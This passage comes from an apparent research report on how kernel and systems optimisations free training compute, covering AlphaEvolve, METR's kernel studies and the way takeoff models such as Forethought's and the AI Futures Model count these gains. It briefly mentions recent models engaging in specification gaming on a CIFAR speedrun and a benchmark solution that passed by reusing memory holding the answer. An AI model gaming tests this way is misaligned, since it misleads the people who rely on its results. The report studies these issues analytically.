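Two other benchmarks avoid mixing changes by each allowing only one kind. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, also measures the time to reach a target quality. In its closed division, entrants train the same reference model by essentially the same method. If a company submits results from successive versions of its software on the same number of identical chips, the difference in time isolates the effect of systems work.

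AlgoPerf instead fixes the hardware, software framework and models, and entrants compete on the training algorithm, such as the optimizer. It still measures elapsed time, so an optimizer that needs fewer steps gets less credit if each step takes longer. Neither benchmark would fully reward a change like FlexAttention in the speedrun, where contributors changed the model and the kernels together.

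The speedrun contains a few comparisons like MLPerf's. Upgrading PyTorch in October 2024 cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, or about 8%. A similar upgrade in 2025 cut it from 178 to 173.8 seconds, or 2.4%. Byrnes's argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* would predict these smaller gains. He guesses that systems work on a fixed setup might give a 20× improvement over a careless first version, but perhaps 3× if developers have already made the easy improvements.

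### Gains before 2024

The speedrun's starting point already included FlashAttention and other fast kernels, so the speedrun's measured speedup excludes most of the systems progress made after OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that progress from the cost of training the largest GPT-2, which fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in Karpathy's 2024 replication. It divides the 74-fold reduction by 11× for cheaper hardware and 3× for fewer FLOP, which leaves about 2.25× for better utilization and other systems gains.

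But the hardware figure looks too high, because it uses a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit rate. With the lower peak, hardware improved about 5.5× and the remainder doubles to 4.5×. Neither figure is precise, since according to the original analysis, prices and the number of passes through GPT-2's data could each be off by a factor of four.

Parker Whitfill's estimate implies a much larger systems gain. According to METR, Whitfill finds a total speed-up of 707× on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. He finds that FLOP efficiency improved about 1.6–1.7× a year, which compounds to 27–41× over seven years. Higher throughput would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 17–26×.

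The two estimates probably differ so much because they treat number formats differently. On a fixed modern chip, moving from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic is a large software gain. The cost-based estimate uses low-precision peak rates for the old and new hardware, so that gain counts as hardware progress. The smaller estimate is safer to combine with a hardware trend, since the larger one may count the same shift twice.

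### nanochat and the $73 GPT-2

Karpathy's more recent project, nanochat, trains a small chatbot from scratch. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy reports that it beats GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 in total. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

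Unlike the speedrun, this comparison includes a change of hardware. Byrnes suggests the following split, which he says he didn't check in detail:

| Source | Factor | Share of log total |
|---|---|---|
| Lower hardware costs | 6× | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Systems work | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Byrnes's split is a guess, but chip specifications and prices support the hardware factor. A TPU v3 device had a peak of 420 trillion FLOP/s and cost $8 an hour, while nanochat's H100s each have a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and cost about $3 an hour. Peak performance per dollar therefore rose 6.3×, which leaves about 94× for everything else, close to the 100× that Byrnes's other three factors give.

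The breakdown of that 94× is much less certain. The 2.5× for systems work is near the low end of the 2.25–4.5× range for GPT-2 up to 2024. The data factor could be too high. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests that better text, for a dataset of the same size, gave only 2–4×, and that developers gained more by avoiding repeated passes over the same data and choosing a better dataset size. Better data also improves results on tests like CORE more than it improves loss, because nanochat trains on educational text and CORE tests knowledge and reasoning.

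### How well the results carry over to large clusters

Some of the speedrun's algorithms work at much larger scale. The best example is Muon, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted. Karpathy says that many of nanochat's recent improvements also came from the speedrun. nanochat's own contest should produce more improvements that carry over, because nanochat accepts only changes that work across models of different depths.

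Jordan tested the October 2024 version of the speedrun on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, for $233 instead of $576, a gain of 2.5×. At the time, the speedrun at 124 million parameters was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as its starting point. On a log scale, the gain at the larger size was about 70% of the gain at the smaller size, although the two comparisons use different targets. Jordan agrees that some of the methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

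The systems results are a poorer guide to frontier training. A 124-million-parameter model fits easily on each chip, so entrants don't need to split it across machines, and a run that lasts seconds rarely has to recover from a hardware failure. Three successive records came from improving how the eight chips exchange gradients, the error signals used to update the model, and together they saved only 1.5%. Communication takes up a far larger share of the time on large clusters, and NVIDIA notes that it increasingly determines how efficiently mixture-of-experts models train across thousands of GPUs.

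There may also be more to gain at that scale. NVIDIA reports 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for pretraining DeepSeek-V3's design on GB300 chips, 3.5 times what Beam's developers got from the same type of chip (about 473 trillion). The models differ, the number formats may too, and a vendor's record attempt doesn't have to produce a finished model. But even if only half of the gap (on a log scale) comes from software, that half would be a 1.9× gain, far more than the 1.1× from better chip use in the speedrun.

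A large possible gain doesn't imply steady growth, though. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that most systems work at scale only offsets the communication overhead of ever larger clusters.

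## How much compute does automated kernel optimization free?

When a developer's engineers have already tuned its code, each automated kernel optimization seems to free about 1% of compute. In the clearest production example, AI-written code made one kernel at Google 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. AI systems get much larger speed-ups on test tasks, up to 70×, but those tasks start from slow code.

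### From kernel speed to a compute multiplier

A kernel that takes a share f of the run time and becomes s times as fast saves f × (1 − 1/s) of the total. For the same chips and the same number of days, the formula already used for FlashAttention then gives the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

The share f usually matters more than the speed-up s:

| Kernel speed-up (s) | Kernel takes 5% of run time | 20% | 50% |
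|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23× | 1.01× | 1.04× | 1.10× |
| 2× | 1.03× | 1.11× | 1.33× |
| 70× | 1.05× | 1.25× | 1.97× |
| No limit | 1.05× | 1.25× | 2.00× |

If several kernels improve, their savings add up, and the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − total share of time saved).

The formula assumes that the rest of the run stays the same, which isn't always true. Chips often compute and exchange data at the same time. If the exchange takes longer than the computation, a faster matrix kernel doesn't shorten the run, because the chips still have to wait for the exchange to finish. The formula can also underestimate the time saved if, as in Beam's training, a new kernel leaves more processors free for communication. A measured change in the time of a whole run is therefore better evidence than an estimate calculated from a kernel timing.

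If an improvement shortens one type of run by a fraction c, and runs of that type use a fraction g of a company's compute, it frees g × c of the company's total compute.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that improves programs. Gemini models propose changes, an automated evaluator runs and scores each version, and the system uses the best versions to prompt the next round.

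Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations before and after. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the size. The team collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve optimize the rule for half of them and tested it on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with a rule written by human experts.

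Gemini's training time fell by 1%, so we can work out the kernel's share of the run:

f = share of run time saved ÷ (1 − 1/s)

If "23% faster" means s = 1.23, the kernel's own time fell by 18.7%, and f is 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or 5.3%. If it means 23% less time, f is 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3%. The kernel therefore took roughly 4–5% of the run's time, but the 1% is rounded, so anything from about 2% to 8% would fit. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a transformer's arithmetic, so this kernel probably handles only a small part of the run's matrix multiplication.

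The compute multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.99, or 1.01×. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days, that saves one day, or 240,000 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the saving is worth $720,000, which is more than enough to justify the work. But it is small next to the growth of frontier training compute, which at 5× a year increases by 1% about every two days.

This is unusually good evidence because the baseline was expert work, the 1% refers to Gemini's whole training time, and Google uses the new rule in production. Correctness was also easy to ensure, since the rule changes only how the kernel divides the multiplication, not what it computes.

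One success doesn't give a yearly rate, however. A developer would need nine or ten such gains a year to match the 1.1× yearly growth in utilization that Epoch AI tentatively found. If AI made the kernels that take up 70% of a run's time 23% faster, the whole run would be 1.15× as fast.

Google DeepMind also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level instructions produced by a compiler, which engineers rarely modify. The team tested each version against the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The kernel was used for inference rather than training. If attention took 20% of the model's run time, a 32.5% speed-up would make the whole model run about 1.05× as fast.

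AlphaEvolve's best-known fleet-wide result comes from job scheduling, not kernel optimization. Google's Borg software assigns jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for placing jobs, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it.

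A forecaster shouldn't add this 0.7% to the 1%, because the 0.7% is a share of all Google's computing and the 1% is a share of Gemini's training time. If Gemini training used a fifth of Google's computing, the faster kernel would free 0.2% of the total.

### METR's 2025 kernel study

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from early 2025, reports much larger gains on much easier tasks. METR started with KernelBench, a set of 270 tasks that each involve making a program in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, run faster without changing its outputs. METR left out the 20 tasks that involve whole language models, removed 45 flawed ones and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Every task ran on a single H100 and involved running a model, not training it.

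METR's agent made up to 300 attempts per task, eight at a time, and built new attempts on earlier ones that had done well. The score was the geometric mean of the best speed-up on each task, counting a task as 1× if no attempt beat the original. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 1.81×, and taking the best result from any model gave 2.01×. Simpler agents that cost less than a dollar per problem reached only 1.05× in the original KernelBench results.

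The baseline was plain, unoptimized PyTorch code. Part of the 2× speedup was therefore available without AI, since PyTorch's own compiler speeds up such code and, as Dao notes, can be turned on with one line of code. METR considers the baseline typical of small research groups but not of large-scale work.

A solution counted as correct if its outputs were within 0.01 of the original's. When the correct outputs are tiny, a kernel that returns only zeros could pass this test, so METR removed such tasks. It also removed one impossibly fast solution that had apparently been given memory still containing the correct answer. A kernel for real training has to meet a stricter standard, because small errors can make a long run unstable.

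METR did not put the kernels into production, and it warned that the results did not show that AI could automate kernel engineering. Its agents failed to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. METR guessed that a leading laboratory spends about five engineer-years on making each model architecture run efficiently, about 100,000 times the resources its agents used. Later in 2025, Dao likewise listed simple kernels as the only type that language models wrote correctly.

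Even so, the agents were already worth using for small projects. METR calculated that using o3-mini to optimize a program broke even after 27 hours of H100 time. Few small projects can hire a kernel engineer, who may cost thousands of dollars per kernel.

### What changed in 2026

AI systems are now much better at this work, so their failures in 2025 are a poor guide to what they can do now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, as reported in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. How much compute automated optimization frees depends more on how much waste is left in a developer's code than on the AI's skill.

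Developers test models for this skill before release. Anthropic's AI research tests for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, include a kernels task and a language-model training task. According to Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small model by a factor of 69.61.

The starting code must have been slow. If the hardware and the number of operations stayed the same, a 69.61× speedup means the original program used at most 1 ÷ 69.61, or 1.4%, of the hardware's peak throughput. If Mythos 5 also switched to a number format with four times the peak rate, the limit rises to about 6%. The original NanoGPT speedrun code already had an MFU of about 35%. Mythos 5 could instead have reduced the number of operations, but that part of the gain would be algorithmic progress, not kernel optimization.

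A contest to train a small image classifier quickly shows the same mixture. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that Fable's best run combined a change to the network with systems work, such as merging the optimizer's operations. Two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, got most of their gains by cutting a padded schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, which makes training 1.08 to 1.17 times as fast without any kernel changes. The post measured each solution over 200 runs. Its title also mentions specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a test but not its purpose, so the newest models still need careful checking.

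In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This 1.8× figure is a saving in human time compared with using an older AI model. It doesn't measure how much faster the script became, so it can't go into the compute formula.

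AlphaEvolve's production gains have been larger outside Google than at Google. daily.dev, summarizing a later Google DeepMind post, reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of a transformer. The chemistry software company Schrödinger got a 4× speed-up in training models of the forces between atoms. At Google, AlphaEvolve had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Gemini's code was already close to the fastest its hardware allowed, although Klarna's and Schrödinger's gains may also include changes to their learning algorithms.

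### Why a 70× benchmark result doesn't free 70× the compute

A speed-up over slow code consists mostly of improvements that a large developer already has:

speed-up over the benchmark's code = speed-up the developer already has × new gain

If a developer's software already runs 60 times as fast as the starting code in Anthropic's test, a 69.61× result on that test would speed it up by only 1.16×, even if every change carried over.

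Dao gives rough figures for how much is left to gain. Relative to kernels written with a low-level tool that gives full control of the chip, PyTorch's compiler reaches about 90% of the speed when memory is the limit and 70–80% when arithmetic is. A perfect rewrite would therefore speed up those kernels by about 1.1× and 1.25–1.4×. If arithmetic limits 70% of the run and memory limits 30%, the new run time as a fraction of the old is:

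0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.795

The whole run becomes 1.26 times as fast for a developer that had relied entirely on the compiler. A developer whose experts have already rewritten the most important kernels would gain less, though some waste can remain even then. Dao found that merging the most commonly used matrix multiplication with the step after it gave a further 7–15% speedup.

*KernelEvolve*, a system built at Meta that searches through successive versions of a kernel, uses a stricter baseline than METR did. It scores each version by its speed-up over compiled PyTorch, so the score excludes gains that the compiler already provides. Compiled PyTorch is still a different baseline from expert code, which Google DeepMind used.

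Single-chip benchmarks also leave out the time that big training runs lose to communication and failures.

Automated tuning could free more compute than these multipliers suggest when a developer changes its chips or model architecture, because old kernels then lose some of their efficiency. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve reduced the time to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A developer that can retune its kernels within days spends less time running new chips inefficiently. Comparing old and new kernels on the same chip wouldn't measure this benefit, which comes from avoiding a drop in utilization.

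The largest gains may also be secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material could include kernel improvements, so it is easier to show from public evidence what benchmark scores don't imply than to rule out larger gains inside the leading laboratories.

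In the table, only run-level and fleet-level gains are compute multipliers, and each applies only to the workload in its row.

| Result | Baseline | Kernel-level gain | Run-level gain | Fleet-level gain | In production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini matrix kernel | Expert-written rule | 1.23× | 1.01× | Under 1.01× | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, job scheduling | Google's existing rule | Not a kernel | Not a single run | About 1.007× | Yes |
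| AlphaEvolve, FlashAttention | Compiler-optimized code | Up to 1.325× | 1.05× if attention takes 20% of the time | Unknown | Unknown |
| METR's 2025 study | Plain PyTorch | 1.81× (o3-mini), 2.01× (best of all models) | Not measured | None | No |
| Mythos 5, small-model training | Slow starting code | Not separated | 69.61× | None | No, a test |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, image classifier | Padded training schedule | None from shorter schedule | 1.08–1.17× from shorter schedule | None | No, a contest |
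| AlphaEvolve at Klarna | Klarna's earlier training speed | Not separated | 2× | Unknown | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve at Schrödinger | Schrödinger's earlier training speed | Not separated | 4× | Unknown | Yes |

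## Where should a takeoff model put these gains?

A takeoff model should usually count kernel and utilization gains as extra compute, and apply them separately to experiments, the main training run and the AI systems that do research. The main models' definitions of software and compute don't make clear which category these gains belong to, and the choice can change the results substantially. In one widely used model, a 1.5× systems gain speeds up research by 2% if it counts as software and by 28% if it counts as compute.

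### How the main models define software and compute

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It multiplies three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In the model, software means effective FLOP per actual FLOP, so a faster kernel can't raise it. The kernel does give a developer more FLOP per dollar. But in the model, FLOP per dollar measures hardware quality, which improves through hardware research, and writing kernels is software research, whether people or AI systems do it.

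Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), uses nearly the same split. Its hardware efficiency starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar, based on an H100 that costs about $40,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is the chip's peak rate, so the calculation assumes 100% utilization. At 40% MFU the figure would be about 3×10¹⁷, still within *GATE*'s range of tenfold in each direction. One cost estimate in Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* is closer to real use, rating an A100 at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a third of its peak.

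In *GATE*, software improvements apply to all existing chips, while hardware improvements apply only to new ones. Kernel gains are measured in units of hardware efficiency, but like software improvements, they can apply to chips already in use. Suppose the world starts a year with 100 units of compute, loses 30 to depreciation and buys 130, ending with 200. If a modeller enters a 1.5× kernel gain as hardware, only the 130 new units improve and the total is 265. Entering it as software gives 300, which is correct if the kernel runs on both old and new chips.

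*GATE* also uses dollars of research spending as the only input to software progress. In the model, better kernels therefore can't speed up software research by making experiments cheaper, no matter where the modeller counts their gains.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, defines hardware as the amount of computing power used, and software as the algorithms and data that turn it into more capable AI. It treats utilization as a way to speed up research. It estimates that a "superhuman coder", an AI that codes as well as the best human engineers but faster and more cheaply, would speed up research 1.2–2× by wasting less compute. This includes catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping failed experiments early, and running the same experiments at higher utilization. The forecast doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

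The estimates of how long humans alone would take to reach the next milestone cap training FLOP at the amount the superhuman coder needed. Under that assumption, a better training kernel can shorten a run but can't make it bigger.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced that forecast, has more places to put a systems gain because it divides a developer's compute among training, experiments and automated coders. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that including experiment compute, which the earlier timelines model lacked, delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also simulates the leading training run, so a new algorithm helps only once the developer has trained a model with it, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

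The AI Futures Model defines software efficiency as effective compute divided by training compute, so a faster kernel counts as a software gain only if training compute is measured in chip time. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out that effective compute cannot be defined without some measure of capability, and that treating training compute as the single number that determines capability is becoming harder to defend.

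| Model | Compute | Software | Natural place for a faster kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | FLOP per dollar × dollars | Effective FLOP per FLOP | FLOP per dollar, though the model improves this through hardware research |
| *GATE* | Stock of chips, in FLOP per year | Effective FLOP per FLOP | Neither: hardware units, but software timing |
| AI 2027 | Computing power used | Algorithms and data | Research speed, under "less waste" |
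| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Held constant | Every source of progress except added compute | Software, by definition |
| AI Futures Model | Split among training, experiments and coders | Effective compute ÷ training compute | Any of the three uses of compute |

### A definition that includes kernels and data that don't

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates progress after AI has fully automated AI research, with the developer's compute held fixed. It defines software as all sources of AI progress other than additional compute, so a kernel that gets more work from the same chips counts as software.

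Counting these gains as software also fits the unit used to measure software progress. Software doubles when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same compute, or gets another equally useful improvement. An inference kernel that lets the developer run 1.5 times as many copies on the same compute is therefore worth log₂(1.5), or about 0.58, of a doubling.

The data used to set the speed of Forethought's model leave out kernel and systems gains. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. It shortens this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, and then to three months because a more capable AI researcher is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. The starting estimate omits kernel gains because it measures efficiency in FLOP, and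 neither adjustment adds them. The model's estimate of returns to software research starts from similar FLOP-based data.

Other forecasters calibrate in the same way. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares two language models with similar scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022 after 5.76×10²³ training FLOP. Qwen-14B scored 66.3% in September 2023 after 2.5×10²³ FLOP, a 2.3-fold reduction.

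The mismatch probably has little effect on the estimate of *past* progress. A six-month doubling time is a fourfold gain each year. If utilization also grew 1.1× a year, the most the record supports, the total gain would be 4.4× a year and the doubling time would fall to 5.6 months. That correction is far smaller than the model's other uncertainties.

The definition of compute matters more for the simulated future, because the simulation holds compute constant, and neither definition accounts for the full effect of a better kernel. If compute means FLOP, AI systems that write better kernels will increase it even though the developer buys no chips. If compute means chips, the kernels count as software, but the model's software term doesn't reduce the chip time that experiments need.

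### Three places where a gain enters

Suppose a systems improvement multiplies the useful operations from each hour of chip time by u. This improvement can affect AI progress in three places.

These gains affect experiments most directly. With the same chips, researchers can run either u times as many experiments a day or experiments u times as large. Forethought argues that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, so researchers haven't been able to run more of them as compute has grown, because leading models have grown too. If a developer uses better kernels to make its main training run 1.5× larger, and its most important experiments have to grow in proportion, it can't run any more of them than before.

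A developer can also use the gain in the main training run, either to get more training compute or to finish sooner.

Finally, once AI systems do the research, inference kernels affect how many of them the developer can run. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a leading developer in 2027 could run 200,000 automated researchers at about 400 tokens per second on 5% of its compute. A 1.5× gain in total output from better kernels would allow 300,000 at the same speed, or might allow 200,000 at up to 600 tokens per second if the kernels also shorten the wait for each token.

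A single value of u can be misleading because these three kinds of work use chips differently. Training processes long texts all at once, in big matrix multiplications, while a model generating text produces one token at a time and spends much of its time reading from memory. Multi-query attention, for example, greatly speeds up generation but not training.

Experiments may have the most room for improvement. Engineers carefully tune the kernels for a months-long training run, but a researcher testing a new architecture for a day may run it on slow, general-purpose code. An AI system that tunes kernels cheaply could speed up that code and let researchers test designs they would otherwise reject as too slow.

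Reinforcement learning makes training harder to separate from inference, because the model generates answers during training and learns from how well they score. The speed of inference kernels therefore determines part of the training time.

### What a 1.5× gain does

Forethought's equations can show the size of each effect. Software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to:

(L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

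L is the amount of research labour and C is experiment compute. The exponent α sets the relative importance of labour and compute. The exponent λ is below 1 because doubling research effort less than doubles progress, in part because people get in each other's way. The last term slows progress as good ideas become harder to find. Forethought's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. After full automation, L is proportional to S, because better software means more or better AI researchers.

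With separate gains for experiments and inference, the formula for the change in research speed is:

research speed-up = u_experiments^(λ(1−α)) × u_inference^(λα)

Both exponents are 0.3. If only experiments become 1.5 times as efficient, research speeds up by 1.5^0.3, or 1.13×. If running AI researchers also becomes 1.5 times as efficient, the speed-up is 1.5^0.6, or 1.28×.

The paper uses a slightly different equation when it estimates how much full automation would speed up research at the start. There λ applies only to labour added in parallel, so extra compute and faster thinking both escape the penalty. This gives larger speed-ups:

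| What becomes 1.5× as efficient | λ applied to all research inputs | λ applied only to parallel labour |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1.13× | 1.22× |
| AI researchers, used as more copies | 1.13× | 1.13× |
| AI researchers, used as faster copies | 1.13× | 1.22× |
| Experiments and more copies | 1.28× | 1.38× |
| Experiments and faster copies | 1.28× | 1.50× |

The second equation is more realistic about labour, since a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't have to coordinate with anyone new. It's less obvious that experiment compute should avoid diminishing returns, because researchers presumably run their most promising experiments first. The difference between the equations is much larger for the automation itself. Forethought assumes 30 copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, and gets a 15× speed-up with the second equation, while the first gives 900^0.3, or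 7.7×.

The AI Futures Model gives similar results for a 1.5× gain. By default, it applies diminishing returns separately to experiment compute and coding labour. If the two have equal weight and AI does all the coding, the research speed-up is 1.14× from experiments alone and 1.26× from experiments and coding together. These calculations leave out research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, which the model tracks separately.

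In Forethought's model, a faster start shortens the whole process in proportion. If both experiments and AI researchers gain 1.5× at the beginning, progress that would have taken 12 months takes about 9.4.

The training run has a separate effect, because 1.5 times as many useful operations adds 0.58 of a doubling of effective compute. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is worth about two months of progress. This one-time gain arrives only when the developer has trained the new model.

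That model can then speed up research further. Forethought estimates that training an AI with twice as much effective compute is as useful as running four times as many copies. On that estimate, 1.5 times the training compute is worth 1.5², or 2.25, times as much labour, which speeds up research by another 1.28×. The estimate is uncertain, and a larger model also needs more compute to run. The developer can avoid this by training a model of the same size on more data, though that may use the training compute less efficiently.

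A developer can use these gains to train an equally good model faster instead of training a better one. This becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. In a variant of Forethought's model, training time has to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, and the developer gives up one doubling of software for each halving. A kernel that makes training 1.5× faster provides 0.58 of a halving with no loss of capability. The developer can't use the same gain for both purposes, so a takeoff model that credits it with both a better AI and a shorter training run counts it twice.

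Entering the 1.5× as software instead of compute gives a very different result. L still rises, which speeds up research by 1.13×. But experiment compute doesn't change, and the S^(−β) term multiplies research speed by 0.90. The combined effect is 1.5^0.05, or 1.02×. S jumps by 0.58 of a doubling, but the model's later behavior barely changes.

The 0.90 has no good justification here. It reflects the assumption that each software improvement makes the next one harder to find. A faster matrix kernel makes the next kernel improvement harder to find, but there's little reason to think it makes better optimizers or training data harder to find.

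The three gains are also unlikely to be equal. Suppose automated tuning makes experiments 1.5 times as efficient because their code was poor, but lets the same compute run only 1.05 times as many AI researchers and makes the main training run 1.01 times as fast. Research would be 1.15 times as fast, while the training run would gain 0.014 of a doubling in effective compute, so a forecaster who looked only at the training run would miss nearly all of the benefit.

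### How well can labour replace compute?

All the results from Forethought's equations assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so enough extra research labour can make up for any shortage of compute. But if an experiment needs a fixed number of operations and no amount of thought can replace it, extra AI researchers will eventually have nothing useful to do.

Economists usually represent the different possibilities with this equation for research input:

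R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Below 1, labour and compute are complements, and the scarcer one limits research. Above 1, they are substitutes. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the earlier formula with α = 0.5.

The table uses this equation with λ = 0.6 and assumes that full automation has already increased labour 900-fold while the number of chips has stayed the same. The last two columns show the further speed-up from a 1.5× systems gain:

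| Elasticity | Speed-up from 900× labour | Further speed-up from 1.5× experiment compute | Further speed-up from 1.5× AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27× | 1.01× | 1.27× |
| 1 | 7.7× | 1.13× | 1.13× |
| 0.87 | 4.6× | 1.20× | 1.06× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 1.28× | 1.00× |

If both gains happen together, the speed-up is 1.28× in every row, because the equation has constant returns to scale. When labour and compute are strong complements, experiment kernels provide the whole benefit and inference kernels almost none. When they are good substitutes, inference kernels provide almost all of it. Before automation, while labour and compute are still in balance, a 1.5× gain in experiment compute gives a speed-up of 1.12–1.14× in every row, so evidence from today's developers may not be enough to tell which row is right.

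The third row uses the AI Futures Model's median setting for ρ, −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements. Even this small drop in the elasticity of substitution below 1 cuts the automation speed-up from 7.7× to 4.6×.

Direct evidence about the elasticity is weak. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it from data on four AI developers and found that labour and compute were substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a version that measures experiment compute relative to the size of leading models. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which is the same issue Forethought raises about experiments near the leading scale.

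Surveys of researchers fit complements a little better. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, reported by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut progress to 0.6 of its current speed, while ten times the compute would raise it to only 1.18×. With an elasticity of 1, the same slowdown would imply a gain of about 1.67×. In a larger Twitter poll, the estimated effect of ten times the compute was between 1.2× and 2×. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers at leading developers depend more on compute and would progress at 0.4 of their current speed with a tenth of it.

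These answers imply that 1.5 times the experiment compute would speed up today's research by between 1.03× and 1.18×, if speed follows a power of compute. That range includes the 1.13× from Forethought's equation. But the respondents were imagining small changes to their own jobs, so their answers are weak evidence about a company with 900 times as much labour.

Abundant labour could also change how much compute research needs. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AI projects with vast amounts of labour could shift to research that depends less on experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect automated coders to find ways to use smaller experiments. Writing better kernels is another way to turn labour into experiment compute. A model that includes the labour spent on kernels but holds C constant will therefore overstate the compute bottleneck.

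The extreme case is the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Extra AI researchers have no effect, so AI can't set off accelerating progress through software alone. The growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If better kernels raised compute growth from 5× to 5.5× a year for both training and experiments, time horizons would grow about 6% faster on a logarithmic scale.

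Kernels are a small exception to the model's rule against feedback. If C counts actual FLOP, AI systems that write better kernels increase C, and the extra compute helps produce better AI systems. But utilization can't exceed 100%, so with fixed chips and number formats this loop ends quickly.

### A separate variable, or part of compute?

A separate variable for systems efficiency would represent this limit. Without changing number formats, a developer at 40% MFU can gain at most 2.5×, and one at 20% can gain at most 5×. Forethought assumes that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, so a modeller who counts kernel gains as software progress lets them grow far beyond what the hardware allows.

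MFU cannot exceed 100%, which bounds the effect. Under Forethought's first equation, raising MFU from 40% to 100% in both experiments and inference, which no real developer could do, would speed up research by 1.73×. Starting from 20%, the speed-up would be 2.6×. The training run would gain 1.3 doublings of effective compute in the first case and 2.3 in the second. These effects are large enough to matter in a takeoff that lasts a year, but each can happen only once. By comparison, Forethought's median guess for the speed-up from automation itself is 8×.

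A separate variable could also include the utilization losses that come with new chips and larger clusters. AI engineers might spend much of their effort preventing these losses, and the model could then be used to estimate what would happen without them. The variable would also keep the three uses separate, which matters most when researchers' experimental code is much less efficient than the main training code.

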